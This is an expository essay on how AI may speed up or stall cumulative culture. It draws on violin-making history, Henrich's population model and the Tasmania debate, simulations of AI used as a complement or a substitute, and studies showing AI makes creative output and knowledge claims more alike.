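# Will AI speed up or stall humanity's cumulative culture?

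## What cumulative culture is and what AI could change

Cumulative culture is the build-up of knowledge, skills and tools over generations, to the point where no individual could have invented them alone. Nobody starting from nothing could make a smartphone or work out the standard model of particle physics in one lifetime. The same is true of many older things, including languages, legal systems and the skills that foraging peoples need to live in a desert. Anthropologists, psychologists and biologists have modelled the process mathematically since the 1980s, and in the past two decades have also reproduced it on a small scale in the laboratory.

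AI systems now take part in cumulative culture by writing text, answering questions, choosing what people see and finding solutions that people had missed. In a 2026 essay in The Conversation, Bentley asked how AI will affect cumulative culture. Some people are confident that AI will speed it up and others that AI will stall it, partly because they mean different things by "progress".

### A sound hole over eight centuries

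Enough old instruments and pictures of instruments survive to trace how the violin's sound hole changed. In *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015) calculated how much sound each historical shape lets an instrument give off. Tenth-century European fiddles had round holes. Makers later cut half-circles, then c-shapes, then slimmer openings with tapered ends, and by the sixteenth century the f-shape that violins still have. Long, thin holes give more power at the low note where the air inside the body resonates, because most of that air flows close to the rim and very little through the middle. From the circle to the f-hole, the rim tripled in length for the same hole area. Air passed through about 50% more easily, and the power of the sound at that note roughly doubled.

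Violin makers in Cremona, Italy, then went further. Nia and colleagues measured 470 violins from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops and found that the f-holes grew about 30% longer over two centuries, which raised the violins' sound power by about 60%.

The makers in those workshops didn't know enough fluid dynamics to plan this, and perhaps they didn't need to. Nicholas Makris, who co-wrote *Power efficiency in the violin*, told MIT News that a maker copying a sound hole with a knife in thin wood misses by about 2%. Some of the holes come out slightly long, and those violins sound slightly fuller. If makers copied the violins that sounded best, the holes would lengthen without anyone planning it. As a rough illustration, suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2% and a workshop always copies the violin with the longest holes out of ten. Each round of copying then adds about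 3%, and nine rounds give the whole 30%.

Nia and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test. They took the expected gap between the largest value in a pool of recent instruments and the pool's average, and divided it by the time between generations of instruments. Change slower than this rate could have happened without design, and the Cremonese change was slow enough. Some radical redesigns of the nineteenth century were too fast to be accidents, and they were also worse at radiating power. The test can't rule out intention, because a maker who suspected that longer was better and added half a millimetre at a time would have left the same record.

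The story involves variation, transmission and selection. Variation is the supply of differences, which here come from slips of the knife. Transmission is the passing of a design from one maker to the next. Selection is the choice of which violins to copy. Researchers who study culture also distinguish social learning from individual learning. Social learning means learning from other people or from what they have made, as when an apprentice traces the master's violin. Individual learning means finding something out by trial, observation or reasoning, as when a maker tries an odd shape and listens to the result. Cumulative culture needs both, because copying alone adds nothing and a discovery that nobody copies is lost when the discoverer dies.

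### The ratchet and the collective brain

A ratchet is a toothed wheel that turns only one way. The psychologist Michael Tomasello used the word for what the violin makers did. In a 1999 passage quoted in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018), he describes how someone invents a primitive version of a tool or practice, a later user improves it, others adopt the improvement "perhaps without change for many generations", and then someone improves it again. The process is like a ratchet because the group keeps each improvement through these long pauses until the next one comes.

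A culture can lose improvements it has already made. The encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) gives the standard example of Tasmania, whose people lost complex tools that their ancestors had made. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributed the loss to changes in their population. A culture can also stop improving. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2022) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees learned one way to solve a problem and then watched three others use a different way. The chimpanzees kept to their own method even when the new one would have brought a greater reward, while human children switched. A group that behaves like the chimpanzees stops improving as soon as everyone has a method that works. On this account, copying alone is not enough for culture to keep improving, and early humans overcame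 this limit through deliberate teaching, in which someone with a better method presses it on people who think they already have a good one.

Researchers disagree about what a tradition must do to count as cumulative. Mesoudi and Thornton reviewed the definitions in use and reduced them to four requirements: someone changes a behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the sequence repeats, producing further improvement. These requirements are loose enough that homing pigeons meet them. When experimenters flew birds in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a novice, the routes grew shorter over five "generations" and ended shorter than those of birds that flew alone or always with the same partner.

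Mesoudi and Thornton also list features of cumulative culture seen so far only in people. Later steps depend on earlier ones, as calculus depends on arithmetic. Traditions branch and recombine. Old devices take on new uses, and inventions create new goals, as the car created a need for rubber tyres. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2021), Derex similarly distinguishes getting better at using a known natural effect from bringing new effects into use, and credits the second with the diversity and complexity of human culture. The distinction matters for AI because a machine could be excellent at refining known designs and contribute nothing to opening new fields, or the reverse.

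The best-known test of cumulative culture is whether the result exceeds what one person could invent alone. The test is hard to apply properly because it requires a person who has learned nothing from anyone, and every volunteer already has a language and years of schooling.

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that inventions come from networks of people. People linked by social learning form a "collective brain", in which a new idea no more depends on a lone genius than a thought depends on one particular neuron. For example, at least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Joseph Swan produced the commercial version. On this view, the rate of invention depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy one another, and how much they differ. Groups also store knowledge collectively. *The origins of human cumulative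 culture* describes a BaYaka population in Congo whose members together knew 32 medicinal plants, though no single member knew them all.

### Three roles for machines

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and argues that AI affects variation, transmission and selection at once. Changing all three together would be unusual, but it has happened before. Between 1300 and 1600, Europe took up gunpowder and other Chinese technology (variation), acquired the printing press (transmission) and came to prize Classical ideals again (selection).

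Machines generate culture when they produce something new for people to use or copy. An early image generator drew a convincing armchair in the shape of an avocado when asked for one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move in the second game that it calculated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Professional players then changed how they played.

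Chatbots transmit culture when people learn from them what other people already knew. Books do this too, but a chatbot can also answer questions and adjust its explanation, which puts it somewhere between a book and a teacher. Brinkmann and colleagues expect chatbots to make documented knowledge easier to find and pass on accurately. They also expect losses where few documents exist, because a system trained on little text in a language handles that language badly, and people who use it to polish their writing may gradually degrade the language.

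Machines select culture when they determine what people come across, as the feeds and recommendations of online platforms have done for years. When Twitter (now X) began suggesting accounts to follow, the accounts that were already most popular benefited most. People also select machines, by choosing which ones to use and by rating answers that companies then use to train their systems.

One system can fill all three roles. A chatbot that suggests a dinner recipe picks one tradition out of many, passes it on, and probably alters it a little.

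### Why a language model is a social learner

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it by starting with a very large set of adjustable numbers and feeding in text, hundreds of billions of words for some models. After each guess, the training procedure changes the numbers slightly so that the model would have rated the actual next piece of text as more likely. After enough training, the program can continue almost any passage. It answers a question by continuing a passage that begins with the question.

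Social learning includes learning from things other people have made, such as text. In that sense a language model is a social learner on a huge scale, and everyone who then learns from it extends the chain of transmission. A library also holds other people's writing, but it isn't called a learner because it returns each page as the author wrote it. A model is much more like an apprentice, because it draws on many writers at once to produce something new that fits the question, with errors and biases of its own.

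*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* concludes from this that such models organise and pass on what people come up with, and depend on people who can observe a changing world, revise their ideas and set new goals: "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." This seems a fair description of a model trained only to predict text, but it fits other systems poorly. AlphaGo Zero, the successor of AlphaGo, learned without any human games. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself and became better than any person, almost purely through individual learning. Developers now combine the two methods, training a model first on human text and then by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, so the leading models of 2026 are partly social learners and partly individual ones.

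### Four things to measure

"Speed up or stall" runs together at least four outcomes:

1. The rate at which the best available knowledge improves, whoever or whatever holds it.
2. The diversity of what is produced, meaning how much the works of a whole group differ from one another.
3. The skills people hold, which show in what they can do unaided.
4. Whether the gains survive if the machines go away.

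These can move in opposite directions. If someone in 1600 had given the Amati workshop a machine that cuts a perfect copy of any violin, the average violin would have improved at once, because every new one would have matched the best. But the 2% errors would have disappeared, and with them the slightly longer holes that would have led to the next improvement. Progress would have stopped after that single jump unless somebody changed the design on purpose. The apprentices would also never have learned to cut, so if the machine had been taken away after thirty years, the workshop would have been worse off than before it came.

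If the machine also carved a thousand different holes, measured the sound of each and kept the best, the workshop might get from the circle to the f-hole in a month. Knowledge would grow quickly, but the apprentices still couldn't cut the holes themselves.

Real violin making went through a mild loss of diversity. Makers imitated one another until the outlines of their instruments settled into a few copied types, according to *Imitation, Genetic Lineages, and Time Influenced the Morphological Evolution of the Violin*. Differences in outline hardly affect the sound, so losing them did the craft little harm. Diversity matters to cumulative culture when one of the variants contains the next improvement, which is hard to know in advance.

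For skills, Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins better than the methods people had developed over decades. Scientists may now spend more effort collecting data for such models and less refining and teaching theories of how atoms interact. Brinkmann and colleagues aren't especially alarmed, because machines might easily regenerate the theories and people would still want them for understanding. These reasons are reassuring about the first outcome but much less so about the fourth.

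### The hopeful and the worried position

Hopeful writers start from the limits of human learning. People copy imperfectly, forget, die, and meet only a tiny part of what others know. Brinkmann and colleagues, who also list dangers, give most of the reasons for hope. They argue that machines can preserve knowledge that would otherwise fade, combine ideas from communities that never talk to each other, and search where no human tradition has looked. Muthukrishna and Henrich, writing before chatbots, thought that real societies were still far from being too connected and would probably keep gaining from more connection. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, on its *Machine Culture* page, expects competition between mixed groups of humans and machines to shape future progress. If lack of access to knowledge and slow search are what hold invention back, AI should speed it up a great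 deal.

The worry that AI will stall culture starts with its training data. The political scientist Carl Öhman argues in *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past* that data are the remains of past events, so a system built from data gives the past power over the present, "a necrocratic order by which the dead reign over the living". In Öhman's view, even real innovation by AI would follow the logic of the past. Taken literally, this argument would also count against the violin makers, who copied the dead too, and AlphaGo Zero is an awkward case for anyone who thinks that AI can only replay human records. A narrower version of the worry is harder to dismiss. If a machine gives everybody a workable answer, people could end up where the chimpanzees were, with no reason to try anything else, and the next generation, or the next model, would have fewer new attempts to learn from.

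## Population size, learning errors and variation

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out how much a group loses when each generation has fewer attempts to choose from. He wanted to explain how a people could lose useful tools over thousands of years while everyone kept copying the best toolmaker they knew. Researchers now use his equations to study how AI will affect cumulative culture.

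### Copying the best person badly

Imagine N people who all learn the same craft, say making fishing nets, with varying levels of skill. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the best net maker from the previous generation. Most of them fall short because they misread a movement, forget a step or have clumsy hands. A few get lucky, or try something of their own that works, and end up better than the person they copied.

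The learning error, α, is how far the typical learner falls short of the person copied. The dispersion, β, is how widely the learners' results spread. When a craft is hard, α is large, and β is small if everybody makes the same mistakes but large if everybody makes different ones.

Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Statisticians use this curve for record values, such as the highest flood of each year, and it suits learners who try several times and keep their best attempt. The curve peaks at α below the person copied. Because of the long upper tail, the average learner does slightly better than the peak, by 0.577β. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, rounded.)

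Henrich derives his result from the Price equation, which splits the change in any evolving population into the effects of selection and imperfect transmission. A shorter derivation gives the same result. Suppose skills in the present generation peak at some level a.

1. The average skill is a + 0.577β.
2. The best of N people stands, on average, at a + β(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that all N people fall below a given level is one person's chance multiplied by itself N times. For a Gumbel curve, this multiplication slides the whole curve upward by β ln N and leaves its shape alone.
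3. The next generation copies that best person, so its skills peak α lower, at a + β(0.577 + ln N) − α.
4. The curve has kept its shape, so the average has moved exactly as far as the peak.

This gives Henrich's formula:

gain per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Learning error (α) holds the group back and dispersion (β) pushes it forward, as slips of the knife did for the violin makers. If a machine cuts perfect copies, α and β are both zero, and so is the gain.

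A larger group has more chances of a lucky result, but the benefit grows only with the logarithm of population size. A group ten times larger gains 2.3β more in each generation.

### The smallest group that can keep a skill

Setting the gain to zero gives the critical population size:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

A group larger than this gets better at the skill. In a smaller one, even the best learner usually ends up worse than the person everybody copied, so the skill declines a little each generation, even though people are as able and careful as before. When α is five times β, a group needs about 83 people to keep the skill. At eight times it needs about 1,700, and at ten times about 12,400. So a shrinking group loses its hardest crafts first and may keep getting better at the easy ones.

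In many societies children learn mostly from their parents, and Henrich allowed for this too. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p. Skills then rise or fall more slowly, but the critical population size stays the same.

### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from what is now mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, isolating the Tasmanians until Europeans arrived. By then the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Earlier Tasmanians were also better equipped. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological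 record about 3,500 years ago.

Henrich argues that isolation shrank the pool of people who learned from one another. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He puts the number of learners for any one craft at 800 to 1,000, because men and women did different work and children and the old didn't take up new practices.

By the formula, a hard craft with α = 8 and β = 1 improves by about 0.9 per generation among 4,000 learners and declines by about 0.5 among 1,000. An easier craft, with α = 5, improves in both groups. This matches a pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer during the millennia in which bone tools disappeared.

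Henrich also compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. Foragers there lived in a similar climate but made bows, seal nets, and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps and seven tools to make, so it is hard to attribute Tasmania's short list of tools to the cold. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and the Fuegians stayed in touch with larger populations to the north.

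The anthropologist Dwight Read thought there was no loss to explain. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), he argued that the Tasmanians had tools good enough for what they did, and that people usually give up a skill because they have changed how they get food or which technology they use. Henrich replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), and a rejoinder, *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, repeated the charge that hunter-gatherer data contradict the model.

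Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) say in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians certainly stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and made necklaces of pierced shell, all of which are harder to make. If the island's population had become too small to sustain difficult skills, those crafts should have disappeared before bone points did.

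This seems enough to show that Tasmania can't support the model by itself. Henrich's partial answer is that some of the bone tools were probably used to sew warm clothes, so the Tasmanians lost a whole craft and not just a sharpened bone. But Tasmania is only one case, and several explanations fit it.

### Who copies whom, and how many

Vaesen and colleagues also disputed the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In simulations where learners copied only their parents, or whatever most people did, larger groups were no more skilled than smaller ones. They argued that field studies mostly show children learning from their parents. They added that a group that has lost its best craftsmen can compensate by practising more, and that people whose nets have become a bit worse may keep using them.

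Henrich and eight co-authors replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, pointing out that the 2004 paper had already covered learning from parents. The link between population size and skill disappears only if nobody ever copies anyone more skilled (p = 0). They also think the field studies show learning in two stages. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, men say they learned most things from their fathers, yet boys and young men learn to hunt from great elephant hunters.

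The reply is convincing on this point. The formula needs some copying of skilled people, but not by everybody all the time.

The evidence on population size is much less settled. Vaesen and colleagues found eight field studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. Only two supported the model. In one, Kline and Boyd compared ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania and found that larger populations had more complex toolkits, though Read (2012) disputes that these data support the model. The other six found no effect of population after accounting for other causes.

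Henrich and colleagues object that the six negative results rely on the same or similar data, and that one of them tested nothing. Their main objection is that the N in the formula is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be very different from the census numbers the researchers used. One dataset treats nine Shoshone groups as nine separate cultures, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. The census figures are also unreliable. For one Californian people, the North Foothills Yokuts, one source gives 360 and another 3,900.

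Because of the logarithm, doubling the population adds only 0.7β per generation, and a tenfold error in the population count would easily hide an effect that small. The null results therefore don't refute the model, but the model hasn't been tested much either, because nobody has measured its key quantity well.

For AI, the average learning error (α) and the variation among learners (β) matter more than population size (N), and at least one study has measured them directly. Henrich and colleagues describe Bell's study of women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. The weavers' skills fit a Gumbel curve better than a bell curve. Bell estimated α and β from these data and found that the group could plausibly lose the skill if its instructors weren't good enough. Tongans had in fact lost the technique after European contact and were reconstructing it with the help of a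 tattered museum specimen.

### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can't vary the size of a whole society, so they vary the size of groups instead. In experiments with knots, jigsaw puzzles and virtual totem poles, larger groups ended up with better skills and products than smaller ones. In one experiment, published by Derex and others in 2013, participants saw how to make a simple tool that brought a small reward and a complex one that brought a larger reward but was easier to get wrong. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and lose the complex one for good.

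Caldwell and Millen (2010) found no link between group size and skill. Henrich and colleagues attributed this to the task being too easy. They could be right, since even a tiny group is above the critical size when a skill is easy to copy, but the explanation may be post hoc.

Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, ran a more thorough comparison with 570 students. The students played a computer game in which they combined materials into tools, used those tools to make better ones, and eventually cut logs and built a totem pole for points. Some worked in groups of two or four for 25 minutes and could look up one another's discoveries at any time. Others worked in chains of four, each starting with the previous person's list of recipes. Scores rose with group size, as the model predicts, and also rose along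 the chains.

The researchers then gave some people, working alone, as much time as a whole chain, in four 25-minute sessions on separate days. They beat both the groups and the chains. By the fourth session they needed about 3 minutes to rebuild what they had made before, while the last person in a chain needed almost 9 minutes to rebuild what others had found. Derex and colleagues don't count this against cumulative culture, because nobody outside the laboratory has four lifetimes to learn in, and culture is a way around that limit.

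They also found that 45% of the combinations a person tried in a pair were new to the group, compared with only 34% in a group of four, because people working side by side kept solving the same problem. Henrich's formula treats every learner as an independent draw, so N is smaller than the headcount when members of a group duplicate one another's work.

### Putting AI into the model

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) adds AI to Henrich's model by letting it change α and β. The paper distinguishes two ways of using AI. In complement use, a person asks for suggestions on an essay and then writes it. In substitute use, the person asks for the essay and hands it in, perhaps after some editing. Both uses make the results better on average, which lowers α, and more alike, which lowers β. Substitute use lowers both by more.

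Zhong and colleagues assume these effects, based on one-off experiments and observational data on what people write. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how AI changes learning from one generation to the next.

In the main simulation, 10% of a population of 1,000 start out using AI, and its use spreads. Using AI as a complement cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while using it as a substitute cuts both by 50%. The population that uses AI as a substitute has the higher median skill at first, but the population that uses it as a complement overtakes it after 18 generations and stays ahead.

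A "generation" here is one round of learning. The figure of 18 is not a forecast, because it depends on settings the researchers picked so that the model would respond clearly to AI.

Henrich's formula shows where the reversal comes from. The figures in this table are calculated from the formula using invented values of α and β. They are not results that Zhong and colleagues report, though the percentage cuts are theirs. N is 1,000, so 0.577 + ln N is about 7.5, and β is 1 before any cut.

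| | Cut in α | Cut in β | Gain per generation if α = 5 | Gain per generation if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | none | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Complement use | 20% | 5% | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| Substitute use | 50% | 50% | 1.2 | −1.3 |

With α = 5, complement use speeds up the ratchet and substitute use halves its speed. To find out when AI helps, subtract the gain without AI from the gain with it. What remains is

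cut in α − cut in β × (0.577 + ln N)

and AI speeds up the ratchet only if this is positive. Complement use lowers α by 1 and β by 0.05. The loss of variation costs 0.05 × 7.5, or about 0.4, so the group comes out ahead. Substitute use lowers α by 2.5 and β by 0.5, which costs 3.7.

Variation matters more in a larger population. Among a million learners, the multiplier is 14.4 instead of 7.5, so AI has to improve accuracy by almost twice as much to offset the same loss of dispersion. Zhong and colleagues' inequality implies this, and in their simulations substitute use did more damage in larger populations. One sentence in their supplement mistakenly states that large populations can better tolerate the loss.

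If AI cuts α and β by the same percentage, as substitute use does here, the formula's result shrinks by that percentage too. Growth slows but doesn't turn into loss, and the critical population size stays the same. In the α = 5 example, AI that halved α would have to cut β by more than two-thirds for skill to decline. So the model supports a worry about slower progress much better than a worry about collapse.

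The last column of the table covers a skill the group is already losing. Substitute use halves the rate of loss. Complement use still does better, but its lead is much smaller, and once α passes about 11, substitute use does better. When a craft is so hard to pass on that the group is forgetting it, accuracy is worth more than variety. Zhong and colleagues also find that the harder a skill is to copy relative to its dispersion, the narrower the range of conditions in which complement use does better.

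### Why substitute use spreads anyway

In the α = 5 example, the average learner without AI ends up 4.4 below the person they copy. The gap is 3.5 with complement use and 2.2 with substitute use. Letting AI do the work therefore gives the average learner the best result this year, whatever everyone else does.

Variation matters more to the group than to the individual learner. A learner who gives up some variation loses 0.577 times that amount but gains much more in accuracy. The group loses 7.5 times that amount because it was relying on the rare person who does much better than expected. But that loss comes a generation later and falls on everyone, as when one boat overfishes a shared lake.

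In Zhong and colleagues' model, each person compares their skill with that of a randomly chosen person and tends to copy the other's way of using AI if the other is more skilled. In a single well-mixed population, substitute use takes over from any starting mix, even when almost everyone starts as a complement user.

The researchers then divide 1,000 people into three groups. One starts without AI, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. People learn their skills inside their own group but can also pick up AI habits from other groups. Now the group with complement users has time to pull ahead, and the others start to imitate it.

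This works only if the boundaries are strong. In 100 runs, complement use spread reliably only when people picked up more than about 90% of their AI habits inside their own group. With weaker boundaries, it sometimes rose for a while by chance, but substitute use then took over.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep some separation from one another, and that developers should build many specialised models on varied data. This conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. They deliberately limited their search to settings in which complement use is better for the group in the long run, so the result shows that group selection can work, but not how often it would. They also don't let substitute users copy the best person in another group. Real companies can buy a rival's product and take it apart, and would then benefit from the rival's variation without contributing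 any.

Separating groups also slows gains, because it makes N smaller. By the formula, with α = 5 and β = 1, a fully isolated group of 100 complement users gains 0.9 per generation, while a single population of 1,000 substitute users gains 1.2. Isolation that protects a good habit could therefore reduce gains more than the bad habit does, unless skills spread between groups more easily than habits.

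### What the model leaves out

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI causes the same percentage cuts in every generation. In practice, they expect users to become more alike, developers to respond by making the systems more varied, and the sameness to return gradually later. Their α also stays the same however much there is to learn. But in the totem game, the share of a session that learners spent rebuilding earlier discoveries rose from 20% after one generation to 35% after three.

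If learning error (α) rises as culture accumulates, growth eventually stops at the level where learning error and dispersion balance. According to the formula, AI that cut both by the same percentage would slow growth towards that ceiling without changing it. AI that cut learning error by a larger percentage than dispersion would raise the ceiling, a benefit the simulation can't capture.

They also assume a single AI system. People who compare several systems might keep more of their variety. But a single system could do more harm than the model allows if its users share its mistakes. Suppose that, on top of the narrower spread, each group of ten substitute users ends up with the same result. The 1,000 learners then make only 100 independent attempts, and the gain in the α = 5 example drops from 1.2 to 0.1, so the ratchet almost stops.

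The model's assumption furthest from today's systems is that AI never invents anything. It only helps people get closer to the best person, and every advance still comes from a human who happens to do better. But AlphaGo came up with its famous move itself, and professionals learned from it. A machine can also make the lucky attempts itself. If it tried 1,000 variants for every learner, with results as spread out as the learners' own, N would be a million instead of 1,000. The gain with substitute use would then rise from 1.2 to about 4.7, well above the 2.5 for people without AI.

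That only works where somebody can tell which variant is best, as they can from the score in Go or the sound of a violin. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues expect people working with AI to reach the best solution faster when the problem is well defined, but they see a long-term risk in heavy use for open-ended work, where the aim is to find new directions.

Finally, the model measures progress per generation, and Zhong and colleagues note that they didn't model progress per year. Each generation might take less time when people learn with AI, so that culture "has already reached a very high level before it is stalled". By then, new technology or a large population of different AI models might have solved the problem of variation.

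This is a large concession, because optimists are counting mostly on speed. In the α = 5 example, substitute use halves the gain per round, so substitute users gain more overall once their rounds take less than half as long. If three rounds fit into the time that one used to take, substitute users gain 3.7 while people without AI gain 2.5. But each round still has to include finding out whose result was best, which takes years for a new way of teaching children to read, however quickly the lesson plans are written.

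## Does AI make people's ideas more alike?

Zhong and colleagues assumed in their simulations that AI narrows the range of what people produce. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, other researchers have tested whether this happens by comparing stories, product ideas, news articles and scientific papers made with and without AI. Most found that AI makes people's work more alike. A few found the opposite, mainly in experiments where people saw AI's ideas mixed in with other people's.

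### More novel and less diverse

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that people who disagree about AI and creativity are often measuring different things. Novelty is how unusual a single work is compared with earlier ones, while diversity is how much the works in a group differ from one another. A tool can raise novelty while lowering diversity.

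Suppose that all the old stories about a district take place in its one town, and that five writers each set a new story somewhere along the road through it. Working alone, they pick places 2 km west of the town, 1 km west, the town itself, 1 km east and 2 km east. The average gap between two stories is 2 km. Now suppose a chatbot tells all five writers about a lighthouse 4 km east of the town. One sets a story there, and the others choose places 3, 3.5, 4.5 and 5 km east. Every story is now further from the town than any of the five was before, so each is more novel, but the average gap between two stories has shrunk to 1 km.

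Lighthouse stories also stop being novel once there are many of them, and someone who reads and rates only one can't notice this.

Researchers make the same comparison with real texts by using a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers. The numbers work like map coordinates, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. A group of texts is less diverse when its pairs are more similar on average.

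### One source of ideas for everybody

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked without AI, another third could ask the language model GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers could use AI.

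Raters scored stories 5.4% higher for novelty when the writer could get one idea from AI, and 8.1% higher when the writer could get five. Writers who had scored lowest on an earlier creativity test gained the most. The highest scorers gained almost nothing, because raters already liked their stories.

The stories also became more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the others in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. Each shift is about a tenth of the range of scores among unaided stories, which was only 8.1 points. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better with AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

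Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. The people who worked without AI all had unique ideas, but 94% of the ideas developed with ChatGPT shared concepts with other ideas, and nine participants independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The paper also describes an experiment in which each person's own list of ideas was about as varied with ChatGPT as with a tool that didn't use AI, but the group's ideas as a whole were less varied. Users therefore can't notice the effect from their own lists. It occurs because many people draw on the same source, even though each of them gets a reasonable variety of suggestions.

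*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI, and found that AI made the work more alike on average. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation between the two averages. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen piece made with AI is closer to the rest of its group than a randomly chosen piece made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

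The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem than when they could say almost anything. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) gives suggesting ways to improve public transport as an example of a constrained task and listing unusual uses for a paperclip as an example of an open one. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, and that the effect occurs outside experiments. Both findings are tentative because only a few studies tested them.

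An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found an effect more than twice as large (0.863 on nearly the same scale). But it used only six measurements of diversity from 1,017 participants, so the later figure is safer to rely on.

Ideas from AI alone are much more alike than ideas from people working with AI. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 with ideas from people in five datasets. The AI's ideas were more alike in all five, by 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. At the upper end, the two sets of similarity scores hardly overlap. This suggests that people restore much of the missing variety when they pick, reject and rework AI's suggestions.

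### Style, facts and scientific topics

Evidence from ordinary writing is mostly about style. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tracked how much the complexity of writing varied between texts in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts. The variation declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts it had already been falling, and the decline became nearly three times as steep.

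Many other things changed in those years, so Sourati and colleagues also ran a direct test. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three language models polish them. Across the paper's datasets and models, rewriting cut the variance of writing complexity by 21–50%. The ideas stayed almost the same, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original.

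In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how diverse language models' claims about a topic are. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

Counting different claims wouldn't be enough, because a claim that turns up once in a thousand answers hardly adds to what people learn. Wright and colleagues used a measure from ecology called Hill-Shannon diversity:

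diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If it makes one of them 85% of the time and each of the other three 5%, its diversity is 1.8.

Every model was less diverse than the first 40 web pages that a Google search found for the topic. The most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621 on average, and the search pages scored 3,110, so GPT-5 was about 16% less diverse. A University of Copenhagen press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly puts GPT-5's shortfall at 18.7%, which is how much more diverse the search pages were than GPT-5. Wright and colleagues consider the gap a minimum, because their method understates the diversity of the search pages.

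These figures describe what a population would see if its members asked in 200 different ways, or read 40 pages between them. They don't show that one person learns less from a chatbot's answer than from the two or three pages they would otherwise have opened. The measure also counts false claims as diversity, and the web contains many of them.

Newer models were more diverse than older ones in three of the four model families, and two of the newest, GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3, made the largest gains. So the gap may have shrunk since 2025, but Wright and colleagues tested no later models. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text and repeat the standard version. On country-specific topics, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia better than the local one in five of the eight countries tested, and matched the local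 one better in none.

When a question has many right answers, more recent models still often repeat the same few standard ones. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar found this when they tested leading models in two subject areas for *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026).

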